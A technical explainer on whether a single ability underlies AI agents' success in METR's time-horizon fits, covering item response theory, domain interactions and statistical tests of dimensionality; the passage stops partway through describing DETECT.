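# Does one ability explain AI agents' success across different kinds of tasks? The single-ability assumption in time horizon fits

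## The time horizon fit and the single ability it assumes

A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability as a length of human working time. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files, read the results and try again. If an agent has a time horizon of two hours, a statistical fit gives it a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method and reports that the horizon of the leading agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

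The time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent keeps running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time horizon can safely be treated as a measure of general capability only if one underlying ability governs success on software, research, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks alike. Otherwise, an agent with a two-hour horizon may be worse at some kinds of work than one with a one-hour horizon.

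### From human attempts to a fitted curve

To estimate how long each task takes a human, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks under timed conditions. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. These professionals are skilled but new to the particular problem, which can greatly lengthen their times. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own code repository, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

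Some tasks have no usable successful human attempt, so their length is an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks at 29%. Measured times and expert estimates are both rough. In a March 2026 research note for METR on the modelling assumptions behind the horizon, Alexander Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

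Each agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's later practice. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task gives a graded score, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. A logistic regression turns the passes and fails into a curve:

logit p = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the human time of the task and p is the agent's chance of success on it. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The regression estimates two numbers for the agent, its time horizon h and the slope β. The slope is how much the logit falls with each doubling of human time. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%.

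If an agent has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a one-hour task is one doubling below its horizon. The logit for that task is therefore 0.6, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or about 65%. The same calculation gives the chance of success for tasks of other lengths.

| Human time of task | log₂ h − log₂ t | logit p | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 1.8 | 86% |
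| 30 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |

The same curve gives a horizon at any other level of reliability. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so this agent's 80% horizon is almost five times shorter than its 50% horizon, or about 24 minutes. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.54 and 0.69.

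An agent with a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. In METR's example, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes humans therefore leaves much unexplained about which tasks an agent solves. If another agent with the same horizon always solves much the same third, one ability may be enough to describe both agents, with some tasks being harder than others that take humans as long, but one ability is not enough if the second agent solves a different third.

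An agent's h depends on all of its results, including those on tasks far from its horizon. Barry showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. He changed the data so that the agent had no failures on tasks under 15 minutes. The estimated 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the record was strictly better, because removing those few failures on easy tasks made the logistic curve steeper.

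### The tasks and their domains

The original study used 170 tasks. METR's enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228, which come from three collections.

| Suite | Tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 | Human time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in software work, such as choosing the right file or completing a word of code |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 157 | About 1 minute to 30 hours | Cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning |
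| RE-Bench | 5 | 8 hours | Open-ended machine learning research engineering |

In a SWAA task, the agent might have to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. In a longer task, of about nine minutes, it must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In another, of about an hour, it must infer the rules for converting data between two formats from examples alone and write a script that does the conversion. In one RE-Bench task, the agent receives a language model with scrambled embeddings (the vectors the model uses to represent words) and must recover as much of the model's original performance as it can.

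METR sorts the tasks into task families, which are much narrower than domains. A domain is a broad kind of work, such as cybersecurity, and includes many families. One family, for example, consists of crossword tasks that differ in little more than grid size. Time Horizon 1.1 has 79 families of between 1 and 20 tasks each. METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families. This stops a large family of near-duplicates from dominating the result. The fit has no corresponding weight or term for domains, so how much cybersecurity contributes to an agent's horizon depends on how many cybersecurity tasks and families METR included.

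Tasks of different lengths also tend to involve different kinds of work. All tasks shorter than half a minute come from SWAA, which has no tasks where an agent works through a problem over many steps. HCAST covers most of the range above four minutes, and few tasks from either suite fall in between. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by the user shash42, pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the length range that then mattered for the best agents, and that most of these were cybersecurity contests and machine learning engineering. A developer who trained hard on those two kinds of work could lengthen its agents' horizons considerably. The post was about the older suite, but the same problem arises at any task length where a few domains supply most of the tasks, because a longer horizon there may reflect skill in those domains.

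METR's estimates have since reached the limit of what this task suite can reliably measure. In January, METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1 and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates. By 8 May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human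 about one work week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Barry's note and Nguyen and Fithian's paper both predate the update and use the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1.

### Ability and difficulty in item response theory

The horizon fit is a relative of item response theory, a body of statistics that psychologists and educational testers developed for examinations. Its purpose is to separate two things that a raw score mixes together: how able the test-taker is and how hard the questions are. In the simplest version, which bears the name of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, each test-taker i has one ability θᵢ and each question j has one difficulty bⱼ:

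logit pᵢⱼ = θᵢ − bⱼ

The analyst has to estimate both θ and b from the whole table of right and wrong answers, so a question counts as hard if few people, or only able people, get it right.

The two-parameter version adds a discrimination aⱼ for each question:

logit pᵢⱼ = aⱼ (θᵢ − bⱼ)

A question with high discrimination sharply separates test takers just above its difficulty from those just below it. When discrimination is low, ability has only a modest effect on the chance of a correct answer. A three-parameter version also allows for lucky guesses. Kwa and colleagues leave guessing out, though some SWAA tasks are multiple choice with a 25% chance of a correct guess. They report that this affects only the horizons of the very early models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

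Both the Rasch version and the two-parameter version with positive discriminations imply that the agent with more ability has the better chance of success on every task, which can be checked against data. Under the Rasch version, the gap between the logits of agents 1 and 2 on the same task is θ₁ − θ₂. The task's difficulty cancels out, so the gap is the same on every task in the suite. Under the two-parameter version, the gap is aⱼ(θ₁ − θ₂), which is wider on some tasks than on others but never changes sign because every aⱼ is positive.

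To get from here to the time horizon, multiply out METR's equation under the condition that all agents share one slope β:

logit pᵢⱼ = β log₂ hᵢ − β log₂ tⱼ

The time horizon model becomes the Rasch equation if we set the agent's ability to θᵢ = β log₂ hᵢ and the task's difficulty to bⱼ = β log₂ tⱼ, where hᵢ is the agent's horizon and tⱼ is the time the task takes a human. An examiner estimates difficulties from the answers, whereas METR bases them on human times. METR can therefore state ability in minutes and hours rather than arbitrary units, and one agent's score does not depend on which other agents METR has tested.

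Unlike both the Rasch and the two-parameter versions, METR's standard fit gives each agent its own slope β, so the curves of two agents can cross. Suppose a second agent has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 1.0. Its 50% horizon is shorter than that of the two-hour agent above, but its 80% horizon is longer, at about 38 minutes against 24. Which agent is better therefore depends on the length of the task, and strictly speaking each agent has two traits. There is some reason to drop the second trait. When Barry removed an agent's results on one task family at a time and predicted them from its other results, the fit with a common slope predicted better than the fit with separate slopes. Nguyen and Fithian therefore use the common slope as their baseline, and they describe their extension, which lets difficulty depart from human time, as a kind of Rasch model.

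### What the assumption says

In psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, a test is unidimensional if one ability per test-taker is enough to explain which questions they answer correctly. For agents, this means that once an analyst knows an agent's ability and a task's difficulty, knowing the task's domain does not improve the prediction of success. Suppose two agents have equal ability, and an analyst learns that a task new to both involves cybersecurity. If cybersecurity tasks are harder than other tasks of the same length, the analyst may lower the predicted chance of success for both agents, but under the assumption the two chances remain equal.

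A time horizon can be defined without assuming a single ability. Nguyen and Fithian average an agent's success over all tasks in some population that take humans a given time, then find the time at which that average is 50%. This definition works however many abilities affect success, provided that the average falls steadily as human time increases. People make the single-ability assumption when they use two agents' horizons to infer which agent will do better on a different mix of work. METR does not encourage that inference. Kwa and colleagues write that a horizon is always relative to a domain, a distribution of tasks and the skill of the people who set the times, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

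The statistical work that has improved the fit does not establish the assumption either. Nguyen and Fithian list the conditions under which a horizon measures what people want it to measure. One is that one number for ability and one for difficulty describe the results well, and that adding more numbers would not fit them significantly better. They assume this condition holds and examine others, mainly how closely the time humans take tracks difficulty.

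METR's published curves cannot show whether a single ability explains agents' success across different kinds of tasks, because METR fits each agent's curve without using other agents' results. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are cybersecurity and half are machine learning. Agent A has a horizon of eight hours in cybersecurity and 30 minutes in machine learning, agent B has the reverse, and every curve has a slope of 0.6. On two-hour tasks, A succeeds 77% of the time in cybersecurity and 23% of the time in machine learning, which averages to 50%. B's rates are the reverse, so they also average to 50%. The two agents' averages match at every other length too, including 71% on half-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. Both agents therefore get the same smooth curve, with a horizon of two hours and a slope of about 0.44, even though A succeeds more than three times as often as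 B on two-hour cybersecurity tasks.

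## Harder domains and uneven agents: two different departures from the simple fit

Two further terms in METR's equation can describe how agents' results depend on the kind of work a task involves:

logit p = β (log₂ h_a − log₂ t) + δ_d + γ_ad

Here a stands for the agent and d for the domain. The domain shift δ_d raises or lowers all agents' logits in domain d by the same amount. If agents have more trouble with cybersecurity tasks than with software tasks that take people equally long, δ is lower for cybersecurity. The agent-by-domain interaction γ_ad applies to one agent in one domain. A positive γ means the agent does better in that domain than its overall ability and the domain shift predict, and a negative γ means it does worse.

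Only a nonzero γ is evidence of more than one ability. When every γ is zero, an analyst can count δ_d as part of a task's difficulty, which becomes β log₂ t − δ_d. The model is then the Rasch equation again, and the gap between the logits of agents 1 and 2 is the same in every domain. When γ is not zero, the gap also includes γ_1d − γ_2d, so it can grow, shrink or change sign from one domain to the next.

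We can therefore infer little about the number of abilities from a large difference between domains. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) splits up the variance in scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of more than 4,000 language models on six benchmarks. Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for 43% of the variance. Interactions between the benchmark and a model's architecture, contributor or type of tuning accounted for only 3% to 5% each. These interactions cover only patterns that groups of models share, and the peculiarities of individual models are part of the 15% residual.

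### Constraints on the new terms

The extended equation has more unknowns than the data can determine. With A agents and D domains, there are A values of h, D of δ and A × D of γ, but only A × D combinations of agent and domain from which to estimate them. Different sets of values can therefore give the same predictions. For example, if β is 0.6, adding 0.6 to every δ and halving every h doesn't change any predicted chance of success.

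The usual remedy is to require δ to sum to zero across domains, and γ to sum to zero across domains for each agent and across agents for each domain. These constraints remove exactly the surplus of A + D unknowns. An agent's h is then the geometric mean of its horizons across the domains. Alternatively, an analyst can choose software as the reference domain and set δ and γ to zero there, so that h is the agent's software horizon. Each other domain then needs one more constraint, such as setting γ to zero for a reference agent.

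The values of δ and γ depend on this choice. When γ sums to zero across agents, they also depend on which agents are in the data. Adding ten agents that are unusually good at cybersecurity would raise δ for cybersecurity and lower every other agent's γ in that domain. To compare agents A and B in a way that doesn't depend on the convention, we can subtract A's logit on a cybersecurity task from its logit on a software task of the same length, then subtract the same difference for B. There is no interaction if this double difference is zero for every pair of agents and every pair of domains.

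### Converting a shift into a change of horizon

An agent's horizon in a domain is the human time at which its logit is zero. Leaving γ aside, this means β (log₂ h_a − log₂ t) + δ_d = 0, so log₂ t = log₂ h_a + δ_d/β, and therefore

t = h_a × 2^(δ_d/β)

A shift of δ logits multiplies the horizon by 2^(δ/β). It multiplies the 80% horizon by the same factor, because it moves the whole curve sideways without changing its shape. The factor depends heavily on the slope:

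| Shift δ | An even chance becomes | Horizon factor, β = 0.3 | Horizon factor, β = 0.6 | Horizon factor, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 35% | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.71 |
| −1.2 | 23% | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| −2.4 | 8% | 1/256 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

When success rates fall slowly as tasks take humans longer, a modest drop in the success rate corresponds to a large drop in the horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a desktop with a mouse, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. At a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's own tasks, this is a shift of −3.2 to −4.0 logits, which turns an even chance of success into a 2% to 4% chance. This shift is still compatible with a single ability, provided that the same agents lead in both kinds of work.

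### Two pairs of agents

Two invented cases illustrate the difference between δ and γ. Both have a slope of 0.6 and two domains, software and cybersecurity.

| | Software horizon | Cybersecurity horizon | Chance on a one-hour software task | Chance on a one-hour cybersecurity task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, agent A | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 50% | 23% |
| Case 1, agent B | 240 minutes | 60 minutes | 77% | 50% |
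| Case 2, agent A | 240 minutes | 15 minutes | 77% | 23% |
| Case 2, agent B | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |

In case 1, one ability per agent and one domain shift explain all four horizons. With software as the reference domain, h is 60 minutes for A and 240 minutes for B, and δ for cybersecurity is −1.2. The conversion factor is 2^(−1.2/0.6), or a quarter, so the cybersecurity horizons are 15 minutes for A and 60 minutes for B. B's logit is 1.2 higher than A's in both domains, so the double difference is zero. The two software horizons and the shift are enough to predict both cybersecurity horizons exactly.

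In case 2, A has the longer horizon in software and B has the longer horizon in cybersecurity. A single ability would have to be higher for A to explain the software results and higher for B to explain the cybersecurity results. No domain shift can reconcile these results, because it moves both agents' horizons in the same direction.

Under the sum-to-zero constraints, both agents in case 2 have an h of 60 minutes. The domain shifts are +0.6 for software and −0.6 for cybersecurity, as far apart as in case 1. Case 2 differs in γ, which is +0.6 in software and −0.6 in cybersecurity for A, and the reverse for B. Without γ, the equation would give both agents a 65% chance on one-hour software tasks and 35% on one-hour cybersecurity tasks, which is wrong for both. Pooling the two domains equally would again hide the difference, giving both agents a one-hour horizon.

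The argument from reversed order does not depend on the logistic curve. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* (Titz, 2025) sets it out for questionnaires. If two measures depend on one hidden quantity, and neither falls when that quantity rises, then one measure cannot rise while the other falls. For example, distance and travel time usually increase together and could look like a single dimension, until a traffic jam makes a short trip take longer than a long one. In Titz's illustration, moving one point to break the order lowers the correlation only from 0.96 to 0.89. A high correlation between agents' results in two domains therefore does not rule out a second ability.

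With real agents, the reversal is convincing only if it is larger than the error in the estimates. Barry's note for METR (2026) reports that the choice of tasks alone often makes horizons for the whole suite uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. Horizons estimated from a single domain's tasks would be less certain still, so even the fourfold leads in case 2 might not be large enough.

### Slopes that differ by domain

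Human time can also be a better guide to difficulty in some domains than in others, so the slope β can differ by domain. METR found a much steeper slope on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, than on its own tasks. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, questions about longer videos were barely harder than questions about short ones. METR suspects that hard programming problems are harder in ways other than length, whereas answering a question about a longer video does not take many more steps.

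Unequal slopes can look like an interaction even when there is only one ability. Suppose agent C has horizons of 60 minutes in software and 15 minutes in cybersecurity, and agent D has horizons of 240 and 30 minutes. D's lead is fourfold in software but only twofold in cybersecurity. If β is 0.6 in both domains, these leads equal 1.2 and 0.6 logits, so some γ must be nonzero. If β is 0.6 in software and 1.2 in cybersecurity, both leads equal 1.2 logits and one ability is enough. To decide between these explanations, an analyst has to check how quickly each agent's success falls as human time increases within cybersecurity.

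Differences in discrimination between domains can also change the size of one agent's lead without reversing it. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a paper on statistics in developmental psychology, gives the general rule that a suitable change of scale can remove an interaction that leaves the order intact, but no order-preserving change can remove one that reverses it. Unequal leads like those of C and D are therefore weaker evidence of a second ability than the reversal in case 2.

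### Statistical models with several abilities

If γ is real, the simplest response is to give each agent a separate ability in each domain and let these abilities correlate. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models on a multiple-choice exam covering 56 subjects. Within each subject, the abilities are scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the models. A model with an ability of 1 in both law and algebra is therefore one standard deviation above the mean in each, but its chance of answering correctly may still differ between them. The question parameters include differences in difficulty between subjects, just as task difficulty includes δ.

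If abilities in different domains are perfectly correlated, they reduce to a single ability. With any weaker correlation, some pairs of agents rank in a different order in one domain than in another. If abilities in two domains follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, this happens for about one in seven randomly chosen pairs, and at a correlation of 0.99 for about one in 22. Xie and colleagues also calculate an overall ability, defined as the set of scores that lies closest in direction to all the subject scores. It summarises the separate abilities but has no separate role in predicting answers.

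In a bifactor model, by contrast, a general ability helps to predict every answer. Hardy and colleagues write the model as

logit p = a_j0 θ_i0 + a_jk θ_ik − b_j

where θ_i0 is the general ability of language model i, θ_ik is its additional ability on benchmark k, and a_j0 and a_jk are the discriminations of question j. According to *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations*, a paper on language testing, a defining feature is that the additional abilities are uncorrelated with the general one. The extended horizon fit has the same form with every discrimination set to one. The general ability is β log₂ h_a and the additional abilities are the values of γ. In case 2, the two agents have the same general ability and opposite additional ones.

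A bifactor model assigns each task to exactly one domain, which doesn't suit tasks that mix several. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) keeps the general ability but replaces the benchmark-specific abilities with additional abilities that can affect performance on any question. Its fitting procedure pulls the result towards a single ability, which makes the estimates more stable when there is little data.

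### Whether one skill can make up for another

When a task draws on several abilities, the statistical model also needs a rule for combining them. In a compensatory model, the logit is a weighted sum, so a strong skill makes up for a weak one. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) gives the standard form, in which each task has its own weight for each skill:

logit p = a_j1 θ_i1 + a_j2 θ_i2 + … − b_j

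A non-compensatory model instead calculates a chance of success for each skill and multiplies them:

p = σ(θ_i1 − b_j1) × σ(θ_i2 − b_j2) × …

The function σ turns a logit back into a probability. A low value for one skill keeps the product low, however high the others are.

The agents of case 2 might attempt a task with two parts, one hour of software work and one hour of cybersecurity. A's logits for the parts are +1.2 and −1.2, and B's are both zero. If the logits add, both agents have a 50% chance of success. If the chances multiply, A has 77% × 23%, or 18%, and B has 50% × 50%, or 25%. If A's software horizon then doubles to eight hours, its chance rises to 65% when logits add but only to 20% when chances multiply, and in the second case no further progress in software could take it above 23%.

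For a long task that mixes coding, research and security work, the non-compensatory form is the better starting point, because the agent usually has to get every part right. Suppose a task has eight coding steps and two security steps, and the agent succeeds 99% of the time on each coding step and 60% of the time on each security step. If the steps are independent, it completes the task 33% of the time. Perfect coding would raise this to only 36%, while an 80% success rate on each security step would raise it to 59%. METR notes that where human time predicts difficulty well, the probability of completing a task may be the product of the probabilities of success at each step. It credits the philosopher Toby Ord with pointing out that the success curve would then be exponential rather than logistic.

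Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reason similarly in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, where they rate task demands and language models' abilities on the same scales. In their illustration, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. They also separate the level of a task's demands from its volume. Ten easy additions are harder to get all right than one, but they require no greater skill at arithmetic. A long task can likewise be hard because it has many steps or because one of them demands a skill the agent lacks, and only the second kind of difficulty depends on which skills the agent has.

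Symbolic planning puzzles provide some direct evidence for the non-compensatory form. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 questions of eight types to language models from three developer lineages and compared fits with one to four abilities. Even the one-ability fit included a baseline difficulty for each question type, so differences in difficulty between types could not be mistaken for a second ability. Two abilities combined by multiplication gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. The researchers interpret one as the ability to work out which actions are possible and what they lead to, and the other as the ability to work out which goals are reachable and what any plan must pass through. Larger language models and longer reasoning improved the first much more than the second.

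Their comparison with compensatory models is less informative. On held-out answers, the average error (measured as negative log-likelihood) was 0.357 for one ability, 0.353 for two added together and 0.325 for two multiplied. But the added version gives both abilities the same weight on every question, so their sum acts as a single ability and can only make predictions that a one-ability model could also make. A compensatory model whose weights vary between questions might have done better. The one-ability fit also lacked discriminations, so part of the multiplied version's advantage may come from its greater flexibility.

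Even in long tasks, an agent can sometimes compensate for weakness in one skill with strength in another. If a task can be solved in several ways, the stronger skill may let the agent avoid the step at which it is weak. For example, an agent that is weak at security but writes code quickly might test a thousand guesses automatically instead of working out the right one. The product form fits best when a step is unavoidable and the agent cannot recover from failing it.

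### Why the axes can be rotated

If an analyst doesn't assign tasks to domains before running a compensatory fit, different sets of abilities can fit the results equally well. In case 2, for example, let s be an agent's logit on one-hour software tasks and c its logit on one-hour cybersecurity tasks. The same agent can be described by a general ability g = (s + c)/2 and a leaning towards software l = (s − c)/2. Software tasks then depend on g + l, which equals s, and cybersecurity tasks depend on g − l, which equals c.

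| | Software s | Cybersecurity c | General g | Leaning l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | +1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Agent B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both descriptions give identical chances of success on every task, including tasks that mix the two skills with different weights. More runs therefore could not show whether the agents really have a software ability and a cybersecurity ability, or a general ability and a leaning. If the agents are points on a plane, switching descriptions only turns and rescales the axes. Any invertible linear change to the abilities leaves the fit unchanged if the analyst makes a compensating change to the task weights. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, note the same freedom in a fit to language models.

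Analysts have to choose one of these descriptions by some other criterion. *Every Trait Counts* (Beisemann, Holling and Doebler, 2025) describes the usual approach. Analysts first fix some weights at zero so that the computation has a definite answer, then rotate the result towards a "simple structure", in which each item depends mainly on one ability. Some rotations keep the axes uncorrelated and others let them correlate. Analysts can instead penalise large weights during the fit, which makes one orientation preferable to the others. Other rotations are designed to produce a general ability, such as the one used in *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data*, whose first axis is always a general factor on which every item depends.

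A general factor that appears after such a rotation is therefore not a finding about the agents. Similarly, a fit that finds four abilities in a table of benchmark scores is stronger evidence for the number of abilities than for the names given to them. Rotation cannot reduce the two abilities of case 2 to one, because the agents' ranking still changes between domains. Assigning each task to a domain before fitting one ability per domain prevents rotation, since a software task can then depend only on the software ability. The non-compensatory form also prevents it, because mixing the abilities would change the separate chances that the formula multiplies.

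## How to test whether one ability is enough

Tests of the single-ability assumption start from a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task, where each cell holds that agent's passes and failures on that task. If one ability is enough, it explains all the correlation between agents' results on different tasks. Any remaining correlation suggests another cause, which may be a second ability but could also be near-duplicate tasks or repeated runs that fail for the same technical reason.

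### Factor analysis and parallel analysis

Factor analysis begins with the correlations between tasks. For pass/fail results, the ordinary correlation is misleading because it depends on how many agents pass each task. If 80% of agents pass one task and 20% pass another, the correlation cannot exceed 0.25, even if every agent that passes the hard task also passes the easy one. Tasks then correlate mainly with others of similar difficulty, so the analysis can find separate abilities for easy and hard tasks when there is only one ability. In agent data, this split could look like a difference between domains, because some domains have longer tasks than others.

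The usual remedy is the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each result depends on a hidden, normally distributed quantity and that an agent passes a task when this quantity reaches a threshold. The analyst counts the agents that pass both tasks, only the first, only the second, or neither. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two hidden quantities that makes these four counts most likely.

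The analyst then calculates the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. Each eigenvalue measures how much variance one component accounts for, and for 228 tasks the eigenvalues add up to 228. Because some eigenvalues are large by chance even when the tasks are unrelated, parallel analysis compares them with the eigenvalues of random data. Debelak and Tran (2016), in *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality*, describe the procedure:

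1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real data.
2. Create many artificial data sets of the same size in which the tasks are unrelated, for example by shuffling the real results.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of each artificial data set.
4. Keep a component if its eigenvalue exceeds the mean, or the 95th percentile, of the matching artificial eigenvalues.

The mean seems to work better when the abilities correlate, and the 95th percentile when they do not. To test for a second ability, a revised version simulates data from a one-factor fit instead of unrelated tasks, which are the wrong comparison because everyone expects at least one ability. It then checks whether the second eigenvalue of the real data is larger than that of the simulated data.

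In Debelak and Tran's simulations, the best variants found the right number of abilities in over 99% of data sets. But those data sets had 200 to 1,000 respondents and at most 45 questions, the abilities were uncorrelated, and all questions in a data set had the same pass rate. Other simulations are less encouraging. *Three approaches to determining the dimensionality of binary items* reports that methods based on eigenvalues were satisfactory only under the most favourable conditions, and *Performance of Parallel Analysis in Retrieving Unidimensionality* reports limited reliability even with tetrachoric correlations. *Assessing Dimensionality of IRT Models Using Traditional and Revised Parallel Analyses* found that traditional parallel analysis with tetrachoric correlations was the best variant when there was one ability, though it may still be unreliable.

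With 26 agents and 228 tasks, the method has little chance of finding a modest second ability. Random-matrix theory predicts that noise alone would give a largest eigenvalue of about 16 for a table of this shape, which is 7% of the total variance. With 1,000 agents, it would be about 1%. Tetrachoric correlations are also unreliable with so few agents, because often no agent passes the harder of two tasks and fails the easier one. The estimated correlation then goes to 1 whatever the true value. The resulting correlation table can be "indefinite", meaning that no real set of variables could have those correlations. In Debelak and Tran's least favourable conditions, the table was indefinite in 30% of data sets with 200 respondents and in under 2% with 1,000.

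Factor analysis can also hide evidence against a single ability when researchers use it to choose which questions to keep. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 71 language models 1,100 medical questions on 11 topics. Within each topic they kept only questions that loaded above 0.30 on a single factor, which left 645. The remaining questions fit one ability per topic partly because the researchers had dropped many that did not.

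### Correlations between residuals

Yen's Q3 measures how strongly results on two tasks are still associated after a one-ability fit. The analyst fits one ability per agent and one difficulty per task, then subtracts the predicted chance of success from the actual result for each agent on each task. For each pair of tasks, Q3 is the correlation between these residuals across agents. If agents that do better than predicted on one cybersecurity task also tend to do better than predicted on another, Q3 is positive for that pair.

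Even if one ability is enough, the residual correlations (Q3) should be slightly below zero, because the model is fitted to the same results it is tested on. To correct for this, Yen suggested adding 1/(L − 1) for a test with L items, according to Winsteps' *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*. This correction is only 0.004 for 228 tasks but matters in short tests. A worked example from the University of Copenhagen instead subtracts the average residual correlation from the largest one. The largest is 0.39 and the difference is 0.47, well above the usual limit of 0.20, so the example concludes that some items depend on each other. It cites *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017).

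A limit of 0.20 on the correlation between two tasks is useless with 26 agents, because a correlation that is truly zero has a standard error of about 0.20 in a sample that small. The 228 tasks form 25,878 pairs, and roughly 8,000 of them would have correlations above 0.20 or below -0.20 by chance alone.

A real domain ability may also produce a Q3 far below 0.20. Suppose the agent-by-domain interaction γ has a standard deviation of 0.3 logits across agents. At a slope of 0.6 per doubling, this typically changes an agent's horizon in a domain by a factor of 1.4. For tasks with about even odds, it changes the chance of success by about 7.5 percentage points, so two tasks in the same domain have a Q3 of only about 0.02. For Q3 to reach 0.20, γ would have to change horizons by a factor of almost three.

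It is therefore better to average Q3 over all pairs of tasks within a domain and compare this with the average for pairs from different domains. The two tasks in each pair should come from different task families, since tasks in the same family can have similar residuals without any broader ability. The same agents contribute to every pair, so the averages are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent pairs. To judge whether the difference is larger than expected by chance, the analyst can simulate data from the one-ability fit and repeat the calculation. The simulated data should be missing the same results as the real data, because missing results can distort statistics based on residuals (*Evaluation of Residual-Based Fit Statistics for Item Response Theory Models*).

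### DIMTEST and DETECT

Strict unidimensionality is almost certainly false for any large set of tasks, since every task needs some knowledge that others do not. The statistician William Stout proposed a weaker condition, essential unidimensionality, which allows many minor abilities as long as each affects only a few tasks. It requires that, among agents with the same level of the dominant ability, the average association between tasks approaches zero as the test gets longer. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (Angelelli, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition to compare a psychological questionnaire with versions written by ChatGPT.

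Stout's DIMTEST checks whether a chosen group of tasks, such as cybersecurity tasks, measures something different from the rest. The analyst sorts agents into sets with the same score on all the other tasks. Within each set, the analyst calculates the covariance between every pair of cybersecurity tasks, then adds up these covariances. Agents with equal scores still differ somewhat in ability, which makes the covariances positive even when one ability is enough, so the test subtracts an estimate of this bias. The test then divides by the standard error, and the resulting statistic gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the cybersecurity tasks depend on the same dominant ability as the others.

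Twenty-six agents are too few for this procedure. There are many more possible scores than agents, so most sets would contain a single agent, and covariance can't be calculated from one agent. The analyst could merge the sets into three of eight or nine agents each, but the agents within a set would then differ widely in ability, which would itself create the association that the test is meant to detect.

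DETECT estimates how large the departure from one ability is. The analyst divides the tasks into groups and, for every pair of tasks i and j, estimates their covariance c_ij among agents of equal ability:

D = 100 × the average of s_ij c_ij over all pairs

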